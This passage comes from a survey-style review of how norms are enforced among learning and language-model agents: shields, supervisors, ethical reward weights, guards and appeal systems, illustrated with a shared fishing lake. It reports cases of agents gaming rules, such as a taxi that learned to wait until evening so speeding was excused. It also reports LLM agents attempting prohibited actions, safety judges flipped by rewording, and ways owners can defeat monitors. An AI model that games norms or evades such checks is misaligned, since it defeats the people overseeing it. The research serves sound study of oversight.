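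### One boat without a governor

An owner can exploit the others without lying, by leaving the governor out of their boat. If the other three boats have governors that limit them to 10 tonnes each and the ungoverned boat takes 20, the total is 50 tonnes and the stock falls. In a round with a certified shortage, the hospital's boat takes 15 tonnes, the other two governed boats take 8⅓ each and the ungoverned boat takes 20, for a total of 51⅔.

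More sophisticated agents could protect the fish stock by reducing their own catches. If the other three predict the 20-tonne catch, they can cut their catches to 6⅔ tonnes each in an ordinary round and keep the total at 40. The owner without a governor then earns 20 credits, three times as much as each of the others, which gives them a reason to remove their governors too. If one of them does and also takes 20 tonnes, the two remaining boats can protect the stock only by staying in harbour.

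### Turning the machinery round

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe another danger besides removing a governor. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they argue that the abilities a robot needs to behave ethically also make it easier to build an unethical one. They demonstrated this with two Nao robots and a game with two buttons, one that earned a reward and one that earned a penalty. One robot played a human who did not know which button was correct. The other was an assistant that knew, and it could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing.

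About once a second, the assistant's software predicted where both robots would end up under each option and scored the result for each of them. A single line of code determined whose score counted:

| Version | What the assistant maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
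| Aggressive | The negative of the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

The aggressive version worked because the "human" always followed the assistant's advice, so people who distrusted the robot would be harder to harm in this way. But people also have to trust an ethical assistant for it to be useful. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical remedy in which a secure server must authenticate a robot's ethical rules, and the robot stops working if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation and legislation.

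The experiment shows how easily someone can reverse this particular design. It gives weaker support to Vanderelst and Winfield's broader claim that developing ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse unless laws prevent it. Ethical robots may make misuse easier, but someone who wants a competitive robot can build a predictor without any interest in ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves note that software agents already compete with people on behalf of their creators.

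The danger also depends on how much the ethical component can do. A governor that only checks catches against a 10-tonne limit contains nothing useful to a cheat, since removing it leaves an ordinary boat. But if a consequence engine can predict the other boats' catches, an owner who changes its goal from the health of the lake to profit can use it to work out when the others will cut back to 6⅔ tonnes and leave room for a catch of 20. This is a reason to prefer the governor where a simple limit is adequate.

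Authentication could still help the lake authority if the authority controls the only dock. It could turn away any boat whose governor is missing or altered, leaving the owner nowhere to land fish. However, the owner could leave the approved software untouched and adjust the scales it uses to weigh the fish in the hold.

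## Constraining agents that learn

An agent that learns develops its own plans, so it may arrive at a way of fishing that its owner never considered. Designers who want such an agent to respect a fixed rule can remove forbidden actions from its options or change the rewards from which it learns.

### How rewards shape behaviour

A reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, but, as Chaput and colleagues stress, nobody tells it which action is correct. The reward shows only how good the chosen action was, so the agent has to try the alternatives to compare them. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. When an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*, the estimate changes as follows:

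Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, the discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. If fishing on the lake lasts a single round, there are no later rewards, and the estimates approach 20 for taking 20 tonnes and 10 for taking 10. The agent learns to cheat, but it has to cheat several times before it learns that cheating brings a higher reward.

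### Shields

A shield removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. Designers usually write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The catch limit could become "always, once a boat has landed 10 tonnes, it lands nothing more until the next round opens". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the history the rule depends on. This one has three states: below the limit, at the limit, and in breach. The software then combines the automaton with a model of the environment and works backwards from the breach to find which actions are safe in each situation.

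The shield applies from the start, while the agent is still exploring. The agent picks the permitted action with the highest estimated value, so it learns to fish as profitably as it can within the limit. If the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule, even in its first round of training. The model must include everything that affects whether the rule is broken, but it can leave out the rest, such as fish prices.

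Some shields let the agent choose freely, then replace any forbidden choice with a permitted one. Either kind could be needlessly strict. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), Alshiekh and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by computing shields that forbid an action only when it could lead to a breach. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also mentions probabilistic shields, which keep a rule with an explicit probability. These are useful when bad weather or faulty equipment means that no action is entirely safe.

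Accessible software for adding shields to ordinary reinforcement learning is still scarce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by introducing TempestPy, a Python tool for building shields.

### A supervisor for conflicting norms

Neufeld and colleagues designed a normative supervisor that, unlike an ordinary shield, can guide the agent even when every action breaks a rule. At each step, it receives the agent's observations, works out which available actions are legal, and restricts the agent to those. It represents norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. For example, the rule that the hospital's boat may land 15 tonnes in a certified shortage overrides the rule that no boat may land more than 10.

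If no action is legal, the supervisor picks the least bad one. Suppose the hospital's boat has a duty to deliver 15 tonnes, but nobody has certified the shortage. Landing 10 tonnes breaks the duty, landing 15 breaks the catch limit, and landing 12 breaks both. The supervisor can reject 12 tonnes without further guidance, but the choice between 10 and 15 depends on how the authority ranks the two norms.

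In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) objects that an action may be legal now but make a later breach unavoidable. The learning agent cannot make up for this, because it learns to predict rewards, not breaches. A temporal-logic shield checks further ahead, but it needs a model of what each action can lead to.

### Rewarding compliance

The alternative to blocking a breach is to make it earn the agent less reward than compliance. This is the most common method in the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed. De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a version called a restraining bolt, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and temporal-logic rules, and it gives the agent extra reward for behaviour that satisfies those rules. The agent also receives information about its progress on each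 rule. For example, if the rule is "report each catch before the next trip", an agent whose own sensors record only fish and weather needs a signal showing whether a report is still due.

Since the profit from a breach can outweigh the bolt's reward, the designer has to know how large the reward must be. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar answer this question in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). They divide the reward into three parts:

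- R₀ is the agent's individual reward, such as income from fish.
- R_N is a penalty for breaking a norm, and is never positive.
- R_E is a reward for praiseworthy actions, and is never negative.

The agent then learns from a single combined reward, R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E), where *w* is the ethical weight. A policy is *ethical* if it achieves the best possible total for R_N and also for R_E. Because the definition treats the two separately, an agent cannot make up for breaches with good deeds. A policy is *ethical-optimal* if no other ethical policy earns more individual reward.

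The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions. If at least one ethical policy exists, there is a positive weight *w* for which every policy that maximises the combined reward is ethical-optimal. The proof eliminates the unethical policies. Each one scores worse than an ethical policy on the ethical part of the reward, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall. The designer finds the largest weight that any of them requires and sets *w* above it, which rules them all out. Some policy must maximise the combined reward, so that policy must be ethical.

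In the one-round version of the lake, cheating earns 20 credits, complying earns 10, and each breach carries an ethical penalty of 1, multiplied by a weight w. Cheating is therefore worth 20 − w, so complying is better only if w is greater than 10. If w is 10, the two are equally good and the agent might learn either. If the system penalises only 80% of breaches, cheating is worth 20 − 0.8w on average, and w must exceed 12.5. The same calculation applies to fining a deployed agent when nobody is fined wrongly. But a designer who trains the agent in a simulation can record every breach, which an inspector on a real lake cannot do.

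### Finding the weight

With more than one round, the designer has to compare whole policies. Suppose an agent fishes for four rounds and prices vary, so that exceeding the limit gains 12 credits in one round, 8 in another and 6 in each of the other two. With a penalty of 1 per breach, the best policy depends on the weight:

| Ethical weight | Best policy | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Exceed the limit in every round | 4 |
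| Between 6 and 8 | Exceed it in the two most profitable rounds | 2 |
| Between 8 and 12 | Exceed it in the most profitable round | 1 |
| Above 12 | Always comply | 0 |

The policies that are best for some weight form the convex hull. The algorithm in *Designing Ethical Environments* computes the relevant part of the hull, finds the ethical-optimal policies in it, and uses them to calculate a weight at which only they are best. In the example, any weight above 12 works. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the aim is to use the smallest weight that still gives this guarantee, to interfere with learning as little as possible. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent.

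The theorem takes the rewards as given, so it does not cover mistakes in them. It also does not apply when no ethical policy exists. For example, if the designer praises a 15-tonne delivery to the hospital and penalises every landing above 10 tonnes, no policy can achieve the best total for both the praise and the penalty. The weight is right only for the rewards used to calculate it. If fish prices double, cheating in a single round gains 20 credits instead of 10, and an agent that is still learning with a weight of 11 will start to cheat.

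A weight also works poorly for an authority that wants to tolerate some breaches. In the example, no weight singles out a policy with exactly three breaches, because the best policy jumps from two to four. A weighted sum also ignores how breaches are spread across seasons. Suppose two agents earn the same and both average one breach a season, but one breaks the limit once every season and the other breaks it ten times in one season out of ten. If the stock can survive one breach a season but not ten, the second agent is far more dangerous. A weighted sum still scores the two agents equally because, as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) shows, it gives the same result whether the designer scores each episode separately or scores only the average.

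### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's thesis avoids weights. He argues that if rewards have no upper bound, an agent trained with penalties may always find a reward large enough to justify a breach. The theorem still holds for finite environments where the designer can calculate the largest gain from a breach, but that calculation is often impossible in practice. His design, π-NoCCHIO, therefore treats rewards and breaches separately. It builds on a later agent by Neufeld, which learns a separate estimate for each.

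The norms are fixed, but stakeholders may disagree about when an exception applies. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that produces arguments from the facts of a situation. In one example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to pick up customers. Law enforcement's avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby. Since nothing defeats that reply, the company's argument fails and the norm still applies. A judging component then sends the agent a signal of −1 for the breach, separate from its reward.

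After training, the agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected breaches and then picks the most rewarding of these. The thesis gives this example for a taxi with a customer waiting nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h. A weighted penalty would produce the same choice with any weight above 40, but the designer would have to raise the weight if fares went up, which the two-stage choice doesn't require. Alcaraz also advises against discounting future breaches in tasks that end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a breach 20 steps away would count for only about 0.12 of a breach now, and the agent might ignore it until it was too late.

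He tested the design on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. After 2 million training steps, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79. It lost the two points because it was off duty and had no right to stop during the morning, and it could not tell exactly when the morning would end. In a second version, where waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, it reached the maximum of 140.5 without breaching any norms. The taxi also learned to obey when a simulated human operator randomly reimposed the speed limit.

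Despite its perfect score, the agent found a way around the rule against speeding. A taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, which could excuse speeding, so the agent learned to wait until evening and then drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. In the lake example, the hospital's agent might learn to let the hospital run low on fish to qualify for the 15-tonne exception. Neither a shield nor a penalty for breaches would prevent this, because every step is permitted.

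A variant of the design tolerates a set number of expected breaches. With a tolerance of one, the taxi in the table would stop on the road and collect 100. In the grid, the taxi using this variant took a short cut across the pavement. Alcaraz compared only these two versions of his design, each with a single taxi. The tests therefore show that the parts work together, but not that they work better than a shield or a weight.

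### Shields for several learners

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, three agents have 125 combinations at every step and ten have almost 10 million. A central shield has to account for these combinations and coordinate all the agents while they run. Giving each agent its own local shield avoids this, but whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do.

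Adalat and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, and the team earns the most if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. Local shields that permit only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does would restrict both agents to 0, so the team would lose its best option. If the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first agent's shield can permit 1.

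The lake is an even harder case. If three boats take 20 tonnes each, they exceed the 40-tonne total by themselves, so no catch by the fourth boat is safe whatever the others do, and its local shield would have nothing to permit. The shields therefore only work if the boats commit to limits on their catches. In a shortage, for example, the other three boats could commit to 8⅓ tonnes each, and the hospital's shield could then permit 15.

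According to Adalat and colleagues, earlier methods handled such commitments only in part. Melcer and colleagues start from a safe combination of actions and add further actions to each agent's list as long as every resulting combination is safe. Brorholt and colleagues let agents rely on each other's commitments, but only in a fixed order, so that two agents can never rely on each other. Adalat and colleagues remove this restriction by checking a whole set of commitments, which they call a contract, at once:

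1. The software confirms that the commitments together guarantee the safety rule.
2. It lists every situation the system could be in, and deletes those in which an agent has already broken a commitment.
3. It deletes any situation in which it cannot give every agent at least one permitted action so that all combinations lead to situations still on the list.
4. It repeats the third step until nothing more drops out. If the starting situation is still on the list, the contract is safe to use.

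Many contracts may pass, and some allow a higher team reward than others. During training, the software therefore tries different approved contracts, each for a block of episodes, and increasingly uses those that have recently brought the highest team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes because the safety proof requires it.

The tests covered six simulated environments and 15 variants of learning algorithms. In one environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule says that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A cautious local shield keeps the runner out of the doorways, since the other two might walk away. If a contract commits them to stay, the runner can go through. In three of the six environments, including this one, ordinary local shields could not be built directly for the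 chosen safety rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary local shields and came close to the results of a central shield. The search covered up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390.

The case for safety rests on the proofs, since the reward curves do not measure it. The proofs assume that the model captures everything relevant to the rule and that every agent's shield stays on. The agents also share a common goal, as robots in one warehouse might. On a lake with four owners, if one owner switches off a shield, that breaks the commitment the other three shields depend on.

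Local shields are even harder to build when agents have limited vision, because an agent may not see what it needs to know about the others. *Generating Local Shields* tests shields for such agents and reports high success in reaching targets, with no collisions, for some combinations. This is encouraging, although avoiding a collision is a simpler requirement than dividing a catch.

### Ethical rewards for several learners

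Rewards for several agents are also difficult to design because the best policy for one agent changes as the others learn. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) aim for an "ethical equilibrium", a combination of policies in which every agent puts the shared ethical objective first and no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

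Their method turns the problem for *n* agents into *n* problems for one agent, once to find the ethical equilibrium and again to find the weight that makes each agent learn its part. They tested it on a game in which agents of unequal ability gather apples to survive and can give apples to a donation box or take them from it. The agents, each trained separately, learned when to give and when to take so that all of them survived.

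The guarantee holds only in environments where some of the agents can fulfil the ethical objective without help from the rest. For example, one person can save a drowning child even if others walk past. The exact method also works only for small problems. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, later introduced an approximate version that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table of estimates.

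The designer also has to decide which agents to penalise when they break a limit together. Suppose all four boats receive the ethical penalty, with a weight of 11, whenever the total catch exceeds 40 tonnes. If the other three boats comply, a boat that takes 20 tonnes earns 20 − 11 = 9 credits, which is less than the 10 it earns by complying. But if the other three take 20 tonnes each, the fourth is penalised whatever it does. It earns 9 credits by taking 20 tonnes and −1 by taking 10, so it cheats too. Four learners could therefore settle on all complying or all cheating, and a larger weight does not remove the second outcome.

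Penalising each boat for its own excess over 10 tonnes solves this problem. With a penalty weight of 11, each boat does better by complying in every round, whatever the others do. But in a shortage, which boats are to blame depends on the norm. If the hospital's boat takes 15 tonnes and the others take 10 each, the total is 5 tonnes too high. The hospital's boat is responsible for the excess under the plain limit, but the other three are responsible under the norms for a certified shortage. The designer has to decide which boats are to blame before training, because the agents will learn whichever division of blame the penalties contain.

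### Guarantees during training and afterwards

The methods differ most while the agent is still learning.

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | No breaches if the model is right | The same, as long as the shield stays on |
| Normative supervisor | No immediate breach while a legal action exists | The same, as long as the supervisor stays on |
| Weighted ethical reward | No protection | No breaches if the agent has learned an optimal policy and the theorem's conditions hold |
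| π-NoCCHIO | No protection | Fewest breaches according to the agent's own estimates, without a formal guarantee |

Without a shield, an agent learns the penalty for breaches by committing some. In Alcaraz's tests, at least 10% of the training moves, or about 200,000, were random. Half of the available moves used the fast speed, so the random moves alone probably produced tens of thousands of speeding violations. These violations do no harm in a simulation, but they would rule out training on a real road or lake.

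An agent trained with a shield has never been able to take an eleventh tonne, so it has not learned to avoid doing so and may take one as soon as somebody removes the shield. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the agent select forbidden actions, but replacing them before they take effect and subtracting points each time, so that the agent learns to avoid breaches without committing any.

Rules also change after training. If the authority lowers the limit from 10 tonnes to 7.5, a designer can recompute the shield and the new limit applies at once. An agent trained with ethical rewards has to learn again and may break the new limit in the meantime. Chaput and colleagues developed two learning algorithms for this situation and tested them in 2023 on agents that share electricity in a simulated neighbourhood. The agents adapted when the ethical part of the reward changed and did better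 than agents using standard algorithms.

If strangers train their own boats, the lake authority can still impose fines, which lower the reward of any boat that goes on learning after deployment. The authority then sets the weight of the penalty, but the boat will probably break the limit a few times before the fines have any effect.

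## Choosing between the approaches

The lake authority can block breaches from outside the agents, monitor and penalise them, ask owners to install rules inside each agent, fit shields to learning agents, or add ethical rewards to their training. How well each approach works depends on the conditions, so the authority needs criteria it can check before it pays for any of them.

### Eight criteria

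| Criterion | What to check | Example on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of guarantee | Which breaches are impossible, and under what assumptions | No boat lands an eleventh tonne at the dock if the scales work |
| Access to the agents' insides | Whether the method works on an agent whose code the authority cannot read or change | A stranger's boat arrives tomorrow |
| Demands on observation | What the authority must measure, when, and about whom | Weight at the dock, or every landing on the shore |
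| Room for exceptions | Whether an agent with a good reason that nobody foresaw can act on it in time | The hospital runs short overnight |
| Cost as agents multiply | How much more enforcement costs when the number of agents doubles | Eight boats instead of four |
| Resistance to gaming | What an agent can gain by looking for a way round, and whether anyone has tested this | A landing on a quiet beach |
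| Explaining and contesting | Whether the affected party can learn which rule and facts decided the case, and have someone else review it | An owner disputes a reading |
| Changing the rules | How many agents need changes after an amendment, and how many breaches happen meanwhile | The limit falls to 7.5 tonnes |

### Rating the five families

In the next table, "good" means good for the authority, so a method that needs no access to the agents is rated good for access. P marks a rating based on a proof, E one based on at least one experiment, and A one based on argument alone.

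| Criterion | Prevention | Monitoring with sanctions | Rules inside the agent | Shield | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Good: no breach by any route the check covers (P) | Poor: breaches fall but continue (E) | Fair: the agent follows its rules, given its beliefs (P) | Good: no breach if the model is right (P) | Fair: the best policy complies, but training involves breaches (P) |
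| Access | Good: works on agents of different designs (E) | Good: needs only their behaviour (E) | Poor: someone must install the code (A) | Poor: must sit between choice and action (A) | Poor: must control the training (A) |
| Observation | Fair: must read each action before it takes effect (A) | Poor: must tell breaches from compliance wherever they occur (P) | Good: the agent reads its own instruments (A) | Fair: needs every fact the rule depends on (P) | Good: a simulator can record every breach (A) |
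| Exceptions | Poor: blocks unforeseen emergencies (A) | Good: the agent can act first and explain later (A) | Fair: can weigh one harm against another (E) | Poor: allows only exceptions written into the rule (A) | Poor: agents can learn to bring an exception about (E) |
| Cost at scale | Fair: one check serves everyone, but looking ahead gets expensive (P) | Fair: inspection grows with the number of agents (A) | Good: each agent checks itself (A) | Fair: local shields need compatible commitments (E) | Poor: exact methods suit only small problems (A) |
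| Gaming | Fair: agents may find another route (A) | Poor: agents file false reports (E) | Poor: owners can remove or reverse the code (E) | Poor: owners can switch it off (A) | Poor: agents find permitted ways to the same end (E) |
| Explaining | Good: each refusal can name its rule (E) | Good: a hearing can come before the penalty (A) | Fair: the rules are readable, but the owner keeps the record (A) | Fair: the reason may lie several steps ahead (A) | Poor: learned estimates contain no explicit rule (A) |
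| Changing rules | Good: the authority updates one check (A) | Good: the authority announces a new limit (A) | Fair: every agent needs an update (A) | Good: a recomputed shield applies at once (A) | Poor: agents have to learn again (E) |

More than half of the ratings rest on argument alone, and most of the experiments behind the others used a single simulated setting.

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake. With two points for good and one for fair, prevention would come first with 11 out of 16, followed by sanctions with 9, rules inside the agent with 8, shields with 7 and ethical rewards with 3. But prevention is worthless if boats can land fish anywhere on the shore. King makes the general point that prevention assumes somebody can build the barrier. The ratings also depend on each other, since a shield's guarantee holds only while the owner leaves the shield on.

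Some ratings also depend on who does the enforcing. Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a single authority, by selected agents with special powers, and by each agent on itself. An authority can monitor agents without access to their code. Criado and Such regard the main drawback of having agents monitor each other as the need for programmers to write the monitoring into them.

Another weakness of sanctions in open systems is that an agent can leave after a penalty and rejoin under a new identity, as *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) points out. If registering a new boat costs 5 credits, an owner can avoid a 40-credit fine by paying 5. A deposit of 40 credits, which the authority keeps if the owner leaves without paying, prevents this but also keeps out newcomers who can't afford it.

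### Stated rules and an outside guard

Few experiments directly compare two families of approaches. In Shi and colleagues' marketplace, an external control layer stopped the breaches that rules in the prompt did not. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, escalating sanctions reduced collusion, while a written prohibition made little difference.

A third experiment gave a different result for stated rules. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents that received a written constitution stopped attempting prohibited actions altogether. Agents under an outside guard attempted them in 51 of 384 episodes (about 13%). The guard blocked every attempt, and the agents then finished the task safely in 44 of the 51 episodes.

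Both arrangements ended with no breaches, but they would probably fail in different circumstances. The constitution works only as long as the agents choose to follow it, so a new model or a stronger temptation could lead them to attempt breaches again. The guard does not depend on their choice, but if it failed, the 51 attempts would become breaches. An authority should therefore record attempts as well as breaches. It should also record completed tasks, because a guard could prevent every breach by stopping all risky work.

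It is not clear why stated rules worked here and failed in the other two experiments. The tasks, the wording and the pressure on the agents all differed. The sellers faced hostile buyers, and the firms had instructions to maximise profit. Until somebody varies these conditions one at a time, it is safer to use a written rule as an easy addition to enforcement than as a substitute for it.

### A filter, a filter with penalties, and no constraint

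De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, tested whether softer penalties improve on a hard filter. They simulated 80 agents in a network where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. Every 10 steps, software chose one of six persuasive campaigns designed to make the agents cooperate more. A language model wrote a basic campaign each time, and the researchers added variants, many of them deliberately manipulative. They compared three ways to choose:

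- With no constraint, the software picked the campaign with the largest expected effect on cooperation.
- With the filter alone, it rejected campaigns that used fear, made exaggerated or misleading claims, or had an intensity above 0.8. It then picked the most intense of the rest.
- With the filter and penalties, it applied the same filter and then weighed expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation and pressure on the agents. This version also cut the dose of each campaign by 30% and made its effects fade faster.

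The study's main measure, the Ethical Cooperation Score, multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1: the cooperation rate, the agents' autonomy, the honesty of the influence on them ("integrity"), and fairness between hubs and other agents.

| Measure | No constraint | Filter alone | Filter with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
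| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Ethical Cooperation Score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The filter produced most of the improvement, raising the score by 0.088, while the penalties added only 0.008. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average scores were 0.650, 0.726 and 0.737, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that hard constraints alone are insufficient, but this result gives that conclusion little support. No condition tested the penalties and the lower dose separately, so the small gain may come from the lower dose.

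The ranking also depends on how the score weights cooperation. De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply the four numbers so that a high value on one cannot easily make up for a low value on another. That supports multiplying them but does not settle how much each should count. If cooperation counts twice (by squaring it), the scores become 0.563 with no constraint, 0.588 with the filter alone and 0.571 with penalties, so the filter alone scores highest. If cooperation counts three times, the system with no constraint scores highest.

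The measure of autonomy is more troubling. The researchers did not test whether agents could make up their own minds. They calculated autonomy as

A = 1 − 0.18 × (average of exposure × susceptibility),

where exposure is how much influence an agent has accumulated and susceptibility is how easily it is swayed. Any method that reduces exposure therefore raises autonomy by definition, and the version with penalties reduces exposure directly.

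A condition with no campaigns would have been a useful comparison. According to the paper's formula for cooperation, an agent with the average starting disposition cooperates about 65% of the time without influence. If dispositions stayed the same and the other three measures were perfect, the score would be about 0.65, close to the score with unconstrained manipulation.

The experiment provides little evidence about what language models do on their own. The unconstrained software chose a fear campaign all ten times, but the researchers had added those campaigns to the candidates. The campaigns that the model wrote itself consistently used moral themes and factual claims. The test of the filter was also fairly easy. The filter rejected 23 of 60 campaigns in the main run, and all 23 exceeded the intensity limit, so a cap on intensity alone would have rejected the same ones.

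### Replacing the agents' model

An owner can change the model behind an agent overnight, so an authority needs to know which protections would survive the change. Marsden and colleagues tested this in their simulated mining settlement. They replaced the five inhabitants, which were rule-based programs, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and kept the same ledger to evaluate every attempted act. Before the test, they had chosen five properties to check.

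| Property | Held with the new model? | Did the runs put it under strain? |
|---|---|---|
| There is one accepted history | Yes | Yes |
| The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Agents can recover their duties from the ledger after a restart | Yes | Yes |
| The ledger never accepts the same work twice | Yes | Yes |
| The ledger never accepts a false claim of completion | Yes | No, because every claim was true |

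The restarts were a demanding test because the language model had no stored memory. When the researchers shut it down in the middle of a task, it restarted with only the information in the ledger. In all three restart runs, it resumed its duties without repeating any accepted work.

In a quiet week, the ledger accepted 321–429 acts by the language model, compared with 16–18 by the original programs. When another agent had reserved a resource, the original programs tried to use it about 40 times per run, while the language model stopped after one to three attempts. The ledger therefore kept the record valid whichever type of agent was acting, but the amount of work done and effort wasted depended on the agent.

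The designers built the ledger to have these properties, so a sceptic could object that it is no surprise that it kept them. Marsden and colleagues answer that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and still have to test whether they do so under load. This is a fair answer, but the ledger's test was limited to one simulated world and one replacement model, with three runs per condition. The result is good evidence that outside prevention still works with a different model, but it doesn't show whether it would work with a hostile one, because again no agent was trying to get round the ledger.

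### When the enforcer is wrong

The ledger in that experiment was reliable, but a separate part of the same settlement shows that an enforcer can go badly wrong without anyone noticing. A tribunal, also ordinary software, had to decide why parts of the mine had collapsed. For each collapse that saboteurs had caused, the tribunal could identify sabotage, blame an innocent agent, or leave the case unexplained.

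One rule made each warning sign carry a note of the reading it had replaced, so that the tribunal could tell a sudden change from an old problem. Marsden and colleagues compared 107 verdicts with and without this rule:

| | Correct | Innocent agent blamed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 75 | 4 | 28 |
| Without the rule | 35 | 44 | 28 |

The tribunal reached as many verdicts without the rule as with it, and left as many cases unexplained. Removing only some of the notes improved one of the monitored indicators while false accusations rose about tenfold. An authority that counted verdicts would have seen no problem. It could find the fault only by comparing verdicts with the truth or by inspecting how the tribunal processed its evidence.

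Poor evidence did the most damage when the tribunal could also consult the agents' beliefs. In another test, the researchers made all the physical evidence unreadable. The tribunal blamed innocent agents in 60 of 102 cases when it had access to those beliefs. Without access, it left all 102 cases unexplained and blamed nobody. Adding truthful eyewitnesses helped somewhat. The tribunal then named the real saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, and false accusations fell from 65 to 55. The lake authority should therefore let its monitor return "undecided", and should be wary of using owners' beliefs about each other to fill gaps in the dock records.

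Enforcers built on language models can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case where a DeepSeek model correctly judged an agent's conduct safe three times in a row. When the researchers replaced some words in the policy with synonyms, or moved an exception to the front, the verdict changed to unsafe. They chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

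Justified exceptions can also mislead such an enforcer. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), language models decided which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing one item, every model tested was more likely to wrongly release a restricted item that resembled it. The effect persisted when several ordinary items came in between, and with refunds it grew as the two amounts became more alike. If a language model ran the lake's dock, correctly accepting 15 tonnes from the hospital's boat might make it more likely to accept 15 from the next boat.

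Deleting the earlier decision from the model's context removed some or most of the problem, so the authority could have the model judge each landing in a fresh session. It could also replay old cases with the norm reworded and the boats reordered, and count how many verdicts change. For a simple weight limit, ordinary software avoids both problems.

### Audit, appeal and separate powers

Tests of this kind find general faults, but an owner who has lost a day's catch needs a remedy for one decision. In Ghoroghi's office building, an agent that thinks the checking software wrongly refused a command can appeal to an independent body, where people decide the case. The software keeps a permanent log of the proposals, the reasons for each refusal, the model's version and margin of error, and the outcome. Those hearing the appeal can use the software's record of past prediction errors as evidence.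 If the refusal was a mistake, the owner receives compensation.

On the lake, the log would contain each boat's weight reading, the limit in force, any hospital certificate, and the date the scales were last tested. Suppose the scales read 10 tonnes when a boat has landed only 8, the gate closes, and the owner loses 2 credits. If the owner complains, a reviewer can use the log to find every other boat weighed on the same scales since the last test, so that the authority can compensate their owners too.

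An appeal means little if the same body writes the rules, carries them out and hears the case. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a separation of powers for agents that belong to different owners. The agents propose and vote on rules for particular tasks, software carries out the tasks within those rules, and people judge disputes and impose sanctions. The judges cannot write task rules, and separate parts of the system collect the evidence. Every agent has a registered human owner, who bears the penalty.

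Ruan and Zhang also set limits on the judges. A panel must have at least five members. No member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type or have a connection to an agent in the system. Each member pays a deposit, which the others can take away by a two-thirds vote.

The judges' deposits are meant to make bribery irrational. If a project is worth *V* and each of five judges deposits *V*/5, an attacker who needs four of them must offer at least 0.8*V* to cover their potential losses. This deters only attackers who would gain less than that, so one who could take the project's full value would still profit.

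The design also relies on "clerk" agents that register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn approved proposals into code. Ruan and Zhang treat these clerks as trustworthy and do not analyse what would happen if someone corrupted one. They acknowledge that nothing protects the system if the judges are corrupt and most agents are hostile. Checks on the enforcer therefore end with people or components that the participants have to trust.

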